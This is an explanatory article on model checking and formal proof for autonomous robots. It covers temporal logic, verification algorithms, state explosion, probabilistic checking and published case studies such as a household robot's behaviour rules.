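# Model checking and formal proof for autonomous systems, and what people understand of the result

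## What it means to prove something about an autonomous system

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a mathematical description of a system, called a model, has a precisely stated property. The model consists of the states the system can be in and the transitions between them. A program called a model checker examines every behaviour the model permits. It either confirms that all of them have the property or returns a counterexample, a behaviour that violates it. Hardware designers had early success with the method, and researchers have since applied it to pilotless aircraft, outdoor robots and household assistants.

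In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018) define autonomous systems as artificially intelligent entities that make decisions in response to input, independently of people. They note that testing is good enough for many engineered products, but argue that autonomous robots need something stronger because the robots depend on elaborate decision-making software and increasingly work where a failure could hurt someone. They propose formal methods, a family of mathematically based techniques that includes model checking.

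### Models, properties and assumptions

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a hospital corridor. A very small model gives the robot three conditions (waiting, crossing, across) and one pedestrian three positions (away, near, in the robot's path), which makes nine combined states. At each step both may move. The robot may start to cross only when the pedestrian is away, and it finishes crossing one step later. The pedestrian cannot get from "away" to the robot's path without first spending a step at "near". If the robot starts out waiting and the pedestrian starts out away, they can reach eight of the nine states under these rules. They cannot reach the ninth, in which the robot is crossing and the pedestrian is in its path, which proves that the two never collide in the model.

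A specification is the set of formally written properties that a system must have. It is usually written in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with expressions for order in time, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". The corridor property becomes G ¬(crossing ∧ in path), meaning that the robot is never crossing while the pedestrian is in its path. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, distinguishes safety properties, which state that nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good happens. The corridor property is a safety property. "The robot eventually gets across", or F across, is a liveness property, and the small model does not have it. The rules allow the robot to start when the pedestrian is away but do not require it to, so a robot that waits forever breaks none of them. Engineers generally want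 both kinds of property, because it is easy to prove that a machine is safe if it never moves.

Unlike the rules about the robot, the rule about the pedestrian's pace is one that no engineer can enforce. It is an environment assumption, a premise about people, weather, sensors or other things outside the system. If the pedestrian can run from "away" into the robot's path in a single step, the proof fails and the model checker returns a counterexample one step long. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a research workshop report, describes pairing a system's assumptions with its guarantees as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow.

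*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves several properties that could each be called safety. Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety covers moving obstacles and requires that the robot be standing still if a collision happens; it assumes a known upper limit on the obstacles' speed. A robot with this property may still stop directly in front of something that cannot brake in time. Passive friendly safety rules this out by also requiring the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to avoid a collision. This stronger guarantee also assumes a minimum for the obstacle's braking power and a maximum for its reaction time.

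### Verification and validation

A hospital might need only passive safety or might need passive friendly safety, and no theorem prover can determine which. Engineers therefore separate verification from validation, a distinction that *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes from an IEEE software-engineering standard. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and can be done by simulation or mathematical proof. Validation determines whether the product "solves the right problems" and serves its users' needs. Hurley and colleagues regard validation as an inherently human task.

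The difficulty is that requirements start out informal. Emerson told Communications of the ACM in an interview that what people really want is "an inherently pre-formal notion", whether a vague idea or a committee's description in English prose. Somebody has to turn it into formulas. The proof starts from those formulas, so it doesn't establish that they match what people wanted.

Other fields use the words differently. In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), validation means checking that the conditions assumed in proving a property also hold in experiment. This checks the model and its assumptions, and a system could pass while doing something nobody wanted. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge the different usages but consider the IEEE's more appropriate for designing autonomous systems.

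### The conditional form of every result

In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, a proved result has the form A → [α]P, where α is the model, A describes the states in which it may start, and P is the property. [α]P means that P holds in every state that a run of α can reach. Assumptions about the environment can be part of A or α. In the corridor example, the limit on the pedestrian's pace is part of the model's moves, so someone who reads only the property won't see it.

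The formula concerns a mathematical object. Carrying it over to a machine takes a further premise, that the model is faithful. A safety proof, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), implies the safety of the physical system only to the extent that the model is an adequate one. Mitsch and colleagues attach the same condition to their own claim that collisions can never occur. Written out in full, then, a result reads: if the model is faithful to the system, and if the environment assumptions hold, then the system has the property. (The proving software must be sound as well.)

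When one of those premises is false, the conditional is still true, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the machine. If a visitor sprints down the corridor and the robot hits him, the proof is still correct, because it did not cover sprinting visitors. A false premise also does not mean that an accident will follow, since the robot may well be safe for reasons outside the model.

In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis defines faithfulness strictly, as a checkable relation between system and model which ensures that whatever engineers verify of the model also holds of the system. Writing 28 years after the first papers on model checking, he said that such models were relatively easy to generate for hardware and harder for software, and that nobody yet knew how to build them at the same level of detail for systems that combine the two. Robots are such systems, and they also operate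 in a physical environment.

Engineers can reduce what they have to assume. Mitsch and colleagues built bounded sensor errors and imprecise actuators into some of their models. They also left quantities such as the maximum speed as symbols, so one proof covers every value an engineer might later fill in. A proof always depends on some assumption about the world, even if only that obstacles have a known maximum speed.

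### Proof, monitoring and testing

Model checking checks whether a model satisfies a property. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sifakis listed the possible answers as "yes", "no" or "I don't know", with diagnostics when the property fails. The method is attractive because the search needs no human guidance once the model and property are ready. The main obstacle is state explosion, the exponential growth in the number of states as a model gains components, and much of the ingenuity in the checking algorithms goes into avoiding it.

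Theorem proving derives the property from the model by rules of logic, and software checks the steps. It does not have to visit states one at a time, so it can handle infinitely many. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera on models that combine a robot's control decisions with differential equations for its motion, and could treat all speeds from zero up to any maximum at once. The usual drawback is the human effort required, because someone often has to find the proof's key idea.

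A runtime monitor is a program that checks the behaviour of a running system so far against a property or a model's assumptions. It can work on a system whose internals nobody has modelled, but its verdict covers only the run it has observed. Unless the specification sets a deadline, a monitor cannot refute the claim that the robot will eventually cross, because the robot could always cross later. A monitor can also support a proof. ModelPlex, a method that *Slow Down, Move Over* uses, checks whether each observed step is one that the verified model allows. If it is, the proof's conclusion extends to the state the real system has just reached.

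Testing runs a particular version of the software with particular settings, say a top speed of two metres per second, and compares what happens with what should happen. A field test needs no model, so it can expose things that a modeller forgot. Simulation makes tests cheap, but it depends on a model of the hardware and the physics, just as a proof does. Either way, the result holds only for the scenarios tried. Edsger Dijkstra described this limitation in 1969, in a remark that people in the field still repeat: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Mitsch and colleagues treat testing, simulation and proof as complements, since a proof can show the absence of bugs in a model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

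### Where model checking came from

In the 1960s computer scientists began to prove programs correct by hand, from axioms describing what each kind of instruction does. The approach worked on small programs but scaled badly; Emerson recalled 15-page papers that proved half a page of code correct. It was also better suited to programs that compute a result and stop than to those that ideally run without end, such as operating systems and flight controllers. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about programs that run continuously. Philosophers had developed this logic in the late 1950s to study how natural language handles time, according to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2012).

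Model checking followed in 1981. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Joseph Sifakis and J. P. Queille in France, realized that if a program has finitely many states, a computer can search them for violations of a temporal-logic formula. In a 1981 paper that Clarke quotes in *The Birth of Model Checking*, he and Emerson called proof construction tedious and argued that it was unnecessary for such systems. Clarke remembered that theoreticians thought the idea trivial and system builders thought it too theoretical. By the time Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award, large hardware and software companies had begun to use the method.

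### What researchers use

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the best recent count of papers on the subject, covering 2007 to 2024. Searches of Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore returned 20,764 results. Removing duplicates and filtering by title, abstract and keywords left 428 papers, and further screening and reading left 181. To qualify, a paper had to concern a system with some autonomy on a physical platform that can move over ground or through water, air or space.

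Of the 181 papers, 130 (72 per cent) use model checking, 24 use runtime verification (monitoring, in the terms above) and 18 use theorem proving. Seventeen generate plans from a specification, and 15 generate controllers from one. These counts overlap because 31 papers combine several approaches. The number of papers that treat at least one component built with machine learning or a similar technique also happens to be 31. Such papers have become more common since 2018, though there were still only six in 2024. Most papers (117) describe the system as states and transitions. They usually express the property in temporal logic, with 90 papers using its ordinary form and 21 a probabilistic one.

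Azaiez and colleagues caution that their search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, so the survey cannot be used to rank these against methods the terms left out. The finding that model checking is more common than theorem proving is less affected, since the search terms included both. A larger limitation is that the survey counts publications, so it shows what researchers try on robots, which may differ from what manufacturers do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports that some techniques well known in academia have still not become regular practice.

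### Three things a person might understand

Azaiez and colleagues suggest that temporal logic may be popular partly because it is easier to explain to stakeholders. This is their interpretation, which they did not test. It also leaves open whether stakeholders would understand the property, the reason it holds, or how the system will behave.

Understanding the property means knowing which behaviours it rules out and which it allows. A hospital manager who hears that the corridor robot is "proved safe" may not realise that a robot could block a doorway all afternoon and still satisfy the proved formula. If the property is passive safety, the manager would need to understand that the robot may stop in front of a moving trolley.

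Knowing that a property holds is different from knowing why it holds. In the corridor, the reason is short: the pedestrian needs two steps to reach the robot's path, and by then the robot has left it. A model checker can search millions of states and return "yes" without producing any such explanation. The inventors of model checking wanted to spare people from constructing proofs, but people who don't construct a proof also miss the explanation it might have given them. A theorem prover does produce a chain of steps, but it may be far too long for anyone to follow.

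Knowing how the system will behave means being able to predict what it does in a given situation. Hurley and colleagues argue that validation requires this ability above all, and they measured it in volunteers. A proof can leave much of a system's behaviour unspecified. The results of Mitsch and colleagues hold for a broad class of control algorithms, so two robots with the same guarantee might take different routes and stop in different places. A person can also have this ability without the other two. A nurse who has worked beside the robot for a month may predict its behaviour well without ever having seen the formula, while the engineer who wrote the formula may be surprised by what the robot does on the ward.

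A proof by itself only establishes a fact about a model, which holds whether or not anybody reads the proof. But the work of specifying and checking a system can teach people a good deal. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Clarke agreed that model checking forces designers to state their requirements precisely. Counterexamples arise only when a check fails, but he said that for many people they matter even more, because they show exactly how an error comes about.

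## How a model checker decides whether a property holds

A model checker searches a transition system, which has a finite set of states S, a set of initial states S₀, and a relation R that contains the pair (s, t) whenever the system can move from s to t in one step. A labelling lists the basic facts that are true in each state, such as "the robot is crossing". Every state has at least one successor, so a run of the system, or path, is an endless sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in S₀ and follows R at every step.

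A state can have several successors. Modellers use this freedom, known as nondeterminism, for whatever the robot does not control. If a person may or may not open a door, the model contains both moves, with no estimate of how likely each one is, and the checker has to consider both. (Models with probabilities or continuous motion need other algorithms.)

### Formulas about paths

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes what happens along a single path. It has four main operators. At position i of a path:

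- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at position i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at some position k ≥ i.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds at every position k ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to k − 1.

The operators can be combined. G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often, because at every moment another occurrence is still to come. F G φ means that φ holds forever from some moment on. "Until" is stronger here than in everyday use, because φ U ψ is false on a path where φ holds forever but ψ never happens.

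A model has an LTL property if every path from every initial state satisfies the formula. A formula and its negation can therefore both fail, each because of a different path.

### A robot and an aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot is either waiting at the side of an aisle (W) or crossing it (C), and the aisle is either clear (0) or occupied by a person (1). If the robot is waiting, it crosses at the next step when the aisle is clear and keeps waiting when the aisle is occupied. A crossing takes one step, after which the robot waits on the other side. People move freely, so the aisle may be clear or occupied at the next step, regardless of whether it is occupied now. The system starts in (W,0).

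The safety requirement is G ¬(crossing ∧ occupied), which forbids the state (C,1). The requirement fails in one step. In (W,0) the aisle is clear, so the robot starts to cross, and a person walks in during the same step. The robot's rule allows this because it relies on an observation that is already one step old.

The designers now add a warning light. It is on when the robot is waiting and the aisle is clear, which means that the robot is about to move, and off otherwise. They also assume that nobody enters while the light is on. The only change is to the moves out of (W,0):

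| Present state | Next states, people moving freely | Next states, with the light and the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| (W,0) | (C,0), (C,1) | (C,0) |
| (C,0) | (W,0), (W,1) | (W,0), (W,1) |
| (W,1) | (W,0), (W,1) | (W,0), (W,1) |
| (C,1) | (W,0), (W,1) | never reached |

To check the requirement, the model checker collects every state the system can reach. It begins with the initial state (W,0) and adds its successor (C,0). From (C,0) it adds (W,1), since a person may step in as the robot steps out. The successors of (W,1) are (W,0) and (W,1), which are already in the collection, so the search is complete. The reachable states are (W,0), (C,0) and (W,1), and (C,1) is not among them, so the property is proved.

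The same procedure works for any finite model. The checker keeps a list of states it has found and a queue of those whose successors it has not yet computed, and it tests each new state against the property. It also records which state led to each new one, so if it finds a forbidden state, it can trace the steps back and print them as a counterexample. If it explores the states in order of their distance from the start, the counterexample is as short as possible. The search time is proportional to the number of reachable states and transitions, which are three and five in this example.

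The designers also want a liveness property, to be sure that the robot keeps working. "The robot crosses infinitely often" is G F crossing, and it fails even with the light. The system can go from (W,0) to (C,0) to (W,1) and then stay in (W,1) for ever, because nothing in the model makes the person leave. Engineers usually repair this with a fairness assumption, in this case that the aisle is clear infinitely often. The formula becomes G F clear → G F crossing, and it holds, because whenever the robot is waiting beside a clear aisle it crosses at the next step. (An assumption that no path of the model satisfies would also make such a formula true, but emptily.)

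### Linear and branching time

Computation tree logic, or CTL, describes the branching future of a state. Each of its temporal operators is paired with a quantifier over paths, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on at least one path from here"). In the aisle model with the light, the CTL formula AG EF crossing is true. It means that from every reachable state there is some way for the robot to cross again, even from (W,1), because the person might leave. The LTL formula G F crossing is false in the same model because the person might never leave. Some properties can be expressed in only one of the two logics, such as AG EF crossing in CTL and F G φ in LTL.

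The choice between "possible" and "inevitable" is easy to miss in an English sentence. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) model several robots that drive across a shared floor, using a language in which components exchange timed messages. They state one requirement as "Eventually, all robots reach their destinations" and formalize it as EF done, which requires only one path on which all of them arrive. To exclude robots that wander without arriving, they also check that no robots collide and that no robot exceeds a set number of failed attempts to find a new route.

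The two logics also differ in how long checking takes. Vardi (1998), in *Linear vs. Branching Time*, described a belief that had dominated the debate since the early 1980s, that specifying is easier in LTL and verifying is easier in CTL. CTL's restricted syntax rules out important properties such as strong fairness, which says that if something is possible infinitely often then it happens infinitely often. The repaired aisle formula has this form. But the time to check a CTL formula grows linearly with its length, while for LTL it grows exponentially.

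A CTL checker works through a formula from the inside out. For AG EF crossing, it first marks the states where the robot is crossing, then marks every state that has a move into a marked state, and repeats this until no new states are marked. The marked states are those where EF crossing holds. It then checks that no unmarked state is reachable. Each operator takes about one pass over the model, which explains the linear growth.

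### Looking for an endless failure

A checker can refute a safety property by finding a single bad state. To refute G F crossing, it has to find an infinite path on which the robot eventually stops crossing for good. It cannot follow an infinite path step by step, so the standard method for LTL searches for a loop in a finite graph.

The model checker first negates the formula so that it can search for a path that breaks the property. The negation of G F crossing is F G ¬crossing, which means that from some moment on the robot never crosses.

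The model checker next builds a Büchi automaton for the negation, a machine that accepts exactly the infinite paths that satisfy it. This one needs only two states, a and b. In a, the robot may do anything, and the automaton may switch to b at any step. In b, the automaton can continue only while the robot is waiting, and it cannot return to a. A Büchi automaton accepts a path if it can process the path while visiting an accepting state infinitely often. Here b is the accepting state, so the automaton accepts a path if, from some point on, the robot waits forever.

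The checker then forms the product of the model and the automaton. Each product state pairs a model state with an automaton state, and both parts move together. The aisle with the light has five reachable pairs. Three combine a with each of the reachable model states, and the other two combine b with (W,0) and (W,1). The state (C,0) cannot be paired with b, because b forbids crossing.

Finally, the checker searches the product for a reachable loop that contains an accepting state. It finds one at (W,1) with b, which has a move to itself. The model states along this path give the counterexample (W,0), (C,0), then (W,1) for ever. This is a lasso, a finite stem leading into a loop. Searching for lassos is sufficient because the product is finite, so any path that visits accepting states infinitely often must return to some accepting pair, which closes a loop. Conversely, following a reachable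 accepting loop for ever violates the property. If the search finds no such loop, the property is proved.

With the fairness assumption, the negated formula also requires the aisle to be clear infinitely often, so a visit to b now counts as accepting only if the aisle is clear. The pair of (W,0) with b is accepting but is a dead end, since the only move from (W,0) is to start crossing. The loop at (W,1) remains, but the aisle is never clear in it. No accepting loop is left, so the repaired property holds.

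A common algorithm, nested depth-first search, finds the reachable accepting pairs and then searches for a path from each one back to itself. It takes time proportional to the size of the product. The automaton for a formula of length n can have on the order of 2ⁿ states, so checking an LTL property can take time exponential in the formula's length. Engineers can often tolerate this because the formulas people write tend to be short, and the size of the model is usually the harder problem.

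### State explosion

Every yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states a model can have. A house with 50 on/off sensors has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of readings, about 10¹⁵, not counting the robot's own states. A checker that processed a million of them a second would need more than 35 years. Adding components also multiplies the number of possible states. Five robots that can each occupy any of 2,500 squares have 2,500⁵ joint positions, or nearly 10¹⁷.

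Trinh and colleagues modelled five robots on a grid of that size, yet in one scenario their checker needed only 19,264 states and 496 milliseconds to cover everything reachable. The number is small because the scenario fixes the map and each robot's starting point, destination, speed and maximum waiting time. The robots follow planned routes, so the order of events is most of what can vary. A positive result therefore applies only to that set-up. When all five robots had the same speed of 0.5 metres per second and the same waiting limit, the checker found a collision after 6,816 states, although several robots in the safe scenario were faster. The identical settings made the robots reach the crossings at the same time.

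Trinh and colleagues also ran each of six scenarios five times in a simulator. All 15 runs of the three scenarios that had passed the model checker were trouble-free, and 10 of the 15 runs of the three that had failed ended in a collision. They regard this as confirming the model, but it's fairly weak confirmation of the passes, because five runs could easily miss a rare collision and because they had adjusted the model until it behaved like the simulated code in selected cases. The failures are more informative. In one scenario, three of the five runs passed even though the checker had found a collision, so one or two simulation runs might well have shown nothing wrong.

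With ten robots and a larger grid, the count rose to 434,615 states and 2,151,259 transitions, more than twenty times as many as with five. When they added more robots or lengthened the routes, the search used up all 16 gigabytes of a laptop's memory. Their decision to store the robots' complete planned routes in every state of the model contributed to this.

### Reducing the work

Clarke says in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but that clever data structures and search algorithms can handle systems with "astronomical numbers of states". Four techniques have made much of this possible. Each exploits some regularity that real designs tend to have, and performs badly without it.

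**Decision diagrams** let a checker handle whole sets of states at once. The checker encodes each state as a string of bits and describes a set of states by a Boolean function that is true for the strings in the set. It represents this function as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the bits in a fixed order, with identical parts merged and tests that make no difference removed. In the aisle example, with one bit for "crossing" and one for "occupied", the safe set contains every state where the two bits are not both true, and the chart needs two tests. If the model had another 98 bits that did not affect this condition, the set would contain about 10³⁰ states, but the chart would still need only two tests.

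The search then proceeds in layers. In one operation, the checker combines the diagram for the states found so far with a diagram for the relation R into a diagram of all those states' successors, which it adds to the set. Each set has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order of the bits, so the checker can easily tell when a new layer has added nothing. However, the diagrams make memory use hard to predict. A diagram that tests whether two 32-bit numbers are equal needs about a hundred nodes if the order alternates between the numbers' bits, but billions if all the bits of one number come first. For some functions, including multiplication, every order produces a very large diagram.

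**Bounded model checking** gives up completeness in order to find errors fast. The engineer picks a number of steps k, and the checker writes a single formula saying that a violation occurs within k steps:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

Here I is true of initial states, and bad is true of states that break the property. Each sᵢ is a separate copy of the model's variables. The checker gives the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true. Any solution is a counterexample. For the original aisle model, k = 1 is enough to find one, with (W,0) as s₀ and (C,1) as s₁. To look for a lasso, the checker adds the condition that the last state has a move back to an earlier one.

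If the formula has no solution, the property holds for k steps but may still fail at step k + 1. The engineer can increase k, and the result becomes a full proof once k steps are enough to cover every reachable state. In the aisle model with the light, two steps are enough. In a large model, the number of steps needed is usually unknown and may be enormous, so bounded checking is mainly useful for finding bugs.

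**Property-directed reachability** (PDR, also called IC3 after its first implementation) also uses a SAT solver but can prove a property without unrolling the model step by step. It looks for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that no move can break, and that excludes the bad states. If there is one, the system cannot reach a bad state, however long it runs.

The property itself may not be such a condition. Suppose the modeller stores the warning light as a separate bit, which the controller sets at every step. The state "waiting, aisle clear, light off" does not violate the safety requirement, but it has a move to (C,1), because people may enter when the light is off. PDR finds such a state by having the solver look for moves from allowed states into bad ones, then works backwards to check whether the system can reach it. The system cannot reach this one, because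 the light is on in the initial state and every move to "waiting, aisle clear" switches it on. PDR therefore adds the condition "never waiting with the aisle clear and the light off". Every move from a state that satisfies both this condition and the safety requirement leads to another that satisfies both, which completes the proof.

For larger models, property-directed reachability (PDR) keeps a series of conditions, where the i-th covers at least every state reachable within i steps. When PDR rules out a state, it tries to drop details from the description of that state so that it excludes many similar states at once. If two neighbouring conditions become identical, that condition is an inductive invariant. If the backward search reaches an initial state, it has found a counterexample. PDR works directly only on safety properties, so liveness properties must be translated first. Its running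 time is hard to predict because in some models it can exclude only a few states at a time.

**Abstraction refinement** starts from a simplified version of the model. The checker groups states together, for example by ignoring a variable, and allows a move from one group to another if any state in the first can move to a state in the second. Every path in the original model then has a counterpart in the simplified one, so a property that holds on all simplified paths also holds on all original paths. The simplified model may also contain paths that the original lacks, which can cause false alarms.

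If the checker ignores the light in the aisle example, it cannot determine when people stay out, so it reports that the robot may go from (W,0) to (C,1). It then replays this counterexample on the full model. The replay fails because the light is always on in (W,0), and the point of failure shows which detail was missing. If the replay had worked, the counterexample would have been genuine. The checker restores the light and tries again, and the proof succeeds. The method saves effort when a property depends on a small part of the system. In the worst case, it restores every detail and ends up with the original model after doing extra work. It also cannot establish CTL properties of the form "there is a path", since the grouping may have added that path.

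Engineers also make abstractions by hand, and in that case no automatic step detects a bad one. Trinh and colleagues replaced smooth motion with jumps between grid squares, which could let two robots pass through each other between jumps. To prevent this, they require a square's side to be shorter than the robot's length divided by √2. Their robots are 40 centimetres long, so the limit is about 28 centimetres, and they used 25.5. They argue that the grid misses no collision if this and two similar conditions hold. They checked by hand, on selected cases, that the model and the code behave alike.

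### The rules of a household robot

The Care-O-bot is a commercially available robot butler with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. At the University of Hertfordshire, it works in a suburban house that researchers have fitted with more than 50 sensors. It chooses what to do from a database of 31 default behaviours. One of them applies when the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told anyone. The robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and says "The fridge door is open!" Each behaviour has a priority between 0 and 90, and if several apply, the robot carries out the one with the highest priority. Some behaviours stop midway if a higher-priority one becomes applicable, but the fridge warning does not.

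In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) translated these rules into a language for modelling teams of people and machines, then automatically translated the result into input for the model checker SPIN. Their simulated person could watch television, move to the kitchen or living room, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. SPIN proved all four properties they tried. One was that if the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually gets there. The check covered 652,573 states and took about 21 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory.

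The kitchen property held in the earlier model but failed in a more detailed one. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the rules by hand for another checker, NuSMV. They included the priorities and interruptions that the earlier model had left out. They also allowed sensors such as the doorbell and the television to take any value at any moment, whereas in the earlier model the doorbell never rang. NuSMV found three of seven properties true and four false, taking less than 13 seconds for each. They could not prove any of the four properties from the earlier study. The kitchen property fails because a more important behaviour may apply at the same moment as the order to go to the kitchen, or may interrupt the robot on its way.

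The robot was designed to answer the door before running other errands, so that failure is not necessarily a fault. The property "If the fridge door is open and nobody has been told, the robot will eventually say so" is also false, because something more important may come first. It becomes true if the formula also requires that the robot has already selected the fridge behaviour, because nothing can interrupt that behaviour. Adding the same condition to the property about the kitchen order does not make it true, because other behaviours can interrupt the trip.

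The NuSMV model allows more to happen than the earlier model but has only 130,593 reachable states, a fifth as many. Dixon and colleagues attribute this to the direct translation, which avoided constructs that the robot's rules did not need, and to leaving out short delays. They used 15-minute steps to represent the hour that the robot waits before it suggests watching television. The number of states a checker searches is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world its result covers.

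Making the simulated person more realistic increases the number of states and the time needed to check a property. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) draws on sensor recordings of one person who lived in the house for about four and a half days. With the original six choices, the kitchen property required 302,160 states. (This figure is lower than the one from 2014 because of a setting that compresses stored states.) Letting the simulated person choose among 26 activities, most of them from the recording, raised the count to 1,122,836. When the model also allowed activities to overlap, as they often did in the recording, the count reached 4,470,619 and the time rose from 10 seconds to almost 15 minutes. The count also depends on the formula. On the original model, a longer property about watching television needed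 576,317 states because its automaton is larger.

All four properties held in all these versions. The kitchen order passed with 26 activities and millions of states, but failed in a much smaller model that included priorities, interruptions and freely changing sensors. Webster and colleagues say the assurance depends on the quality of the environment model.

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, people in the house can also change the set of rules by creating new behaviours for the robot through an interface, and the researchers provided verification support for these. A new behaviour with a high priority can delay or interrupt the existing ones, so a proof about the 31 default behaviours no longer applies once somebody adds another.

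## Proofs about chance, motion and neural networks

The more detailed model of the household robot allowed the doorbell to ring at any moment, but could not represent how rarely it rings. It also could not represent continuous movement or software that learns from data. Researchers have extended formal verification to all three, usually by accepting an approximate answer or a smaller system.

### Markov decision processes

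A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition system with probabilities. Each state offers one or more actions. The choice between them is nondeterministic, but each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) date the first algorithms for checking probabilistic programs to the 1980s, when the main aim was to verify algorithms that make random choices. They consider probabilities essential for robots, which have unreliable sensors and work among people.

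Suppose a warehouse robot has a sensor that sometimes misses a person in the aisle. The model has three states: waiting, across and collision. The robot can cross fast or slowly, and at the slower speed it often detects a person and backs out. The probabilities below are invented, and those for collision are far higher than any warehouse would accept.

| Action while waiting | Across | Back to waiting | Collision |
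|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cross slowly | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the query "maximum probability of collision" is written Pmax=? [F collision]. Let p be this probability when the robot is waiting. In the collision state the probability is 1, and in the across state, where the model ends, it is 0. A fast crossing therefore contributes 0.05. A slow crossing contributes 0.02, plus 0.68 times the probability of a collision after the robot has returned to waiting, which is p again. So p must satisfy

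p = max(0.05, 0.02 + 0.68p)

If the robot always crosses slowly, p = 0.02 + 0.68p, which gives p = 0.02/0.32 = 0.0625. This is more than 0.05, so it solves the equation, and the maximum is 6.25 per cent. Replacing max with min gives the minimum, 5 per cent, for a robot that crosses fast. A single slow attempt is safer than a fast one, but a robot that always crosses slowly makes about three attempts on average, so its total risk is higher.

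Engineers need the maximum when they don't control the choice, for instance when a person makes it. When the robot's controller chooses, they want the minimum, and the actions that achieve it form a policy the robot can follow. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a clear shift in recent years from checking finished systems to generating policies. One project used the method inside the control software of mobile robots in offices and care homes. Another generated policies for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. In a real-world trial, these policies outperformed ones designed by hand.

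For a large model, a checker often solves the equations by starting with p = 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Here this gives 0.05, 0.054, 0.0567, 0.0586 and so on, approaching 0.0625 from below. If the checker stops as soon as the values change little, it may report a risk that is too low. A more reliable tool also computes a second sequence that approaches the answer from above, and stops when the two are close.

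If the robot may also keep waiting, the minimum probability of collision falls to 0, so an engineer would also ask for the probability of getting across. The answers also depend on the model's probabilities, which somebody has to measure or guess. If the probability that a slow attempt ends in a collision is 0.03 instead of 0.02, and the probability that it gets the robot across is lower by the same amount, the maximum probability of collision rises from 6.25 to about 9.4 per cent. Some newer models use ranges instead of exact probabilities to allow for such errors.

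### Statistical model checking

Exact methods must compute a value for every state, so they suffer from state explosion. Statistical model checking simulates many runs of the model, checks each run against the property and reports the fraction that satisfy it. The number of runs needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of states. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 18,400 runs.

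In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) applied the method with this error and confidence to an assembly robot that moves blocks. Their tool translates descriptions of robot software into input for a statistical model checker. The checker reported a probability of 0.499 that the robot would either move the block successfully or, if it dropped the block, start its recovery procedure within a time limit. In the model, the block fell half the time, and the robot checked for a fallen block only before it began to move, so it never recovered from a drop on the way. Henkel and colleagues changed the control program to keep checking during the move, and the reported probability rose to 1. Verification took less than a second.

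They also compared their tool with an exhaustive one on a robot that searches for goals on a grid. The exhaustive tool was faster for grids up to 110 squares wide, but its running time grew exponentially with the width, while theirs grew linearly.

The reported probability of 1 is an estimate, and a program that failed once in a thousand runs would still be within the stated margin of 0.01. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss rare cases, which often matter most in safety work. If a collision happens once in ten million runs, it would take about ten million simulated runs, on average, to see one.

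Nondeterminism is also a problem, because a simulator has to pick an action to continue. If it picks at random in the aisle example, it estimates a collision probability of about 5.3 per cent and misses the worst case of 6.25 per cent. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say the method works particularly well for models in which every choice has a probability, and for properties that concern a limited period.

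### Clocks and continuous motion

A timed automaton adds clocks to a transition system. All clocks advance at the same rate. A move can require that a clock has reached a certain value, or can reset it to zero. Clocks can take infinitely many values, but a checker can group values that no condition in the model distinguishes, which leaves a finite number of cases.

Speed and position change at varying rates, so they need a hybrid model. A hybrid model has a finite number of modes, such as "driving" and "braking", each with differential equations for the motion and conditions for switching to another mode. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid model whether it can reach a bad state, so verification tools approximate or rely on a person to supply part of the proof.

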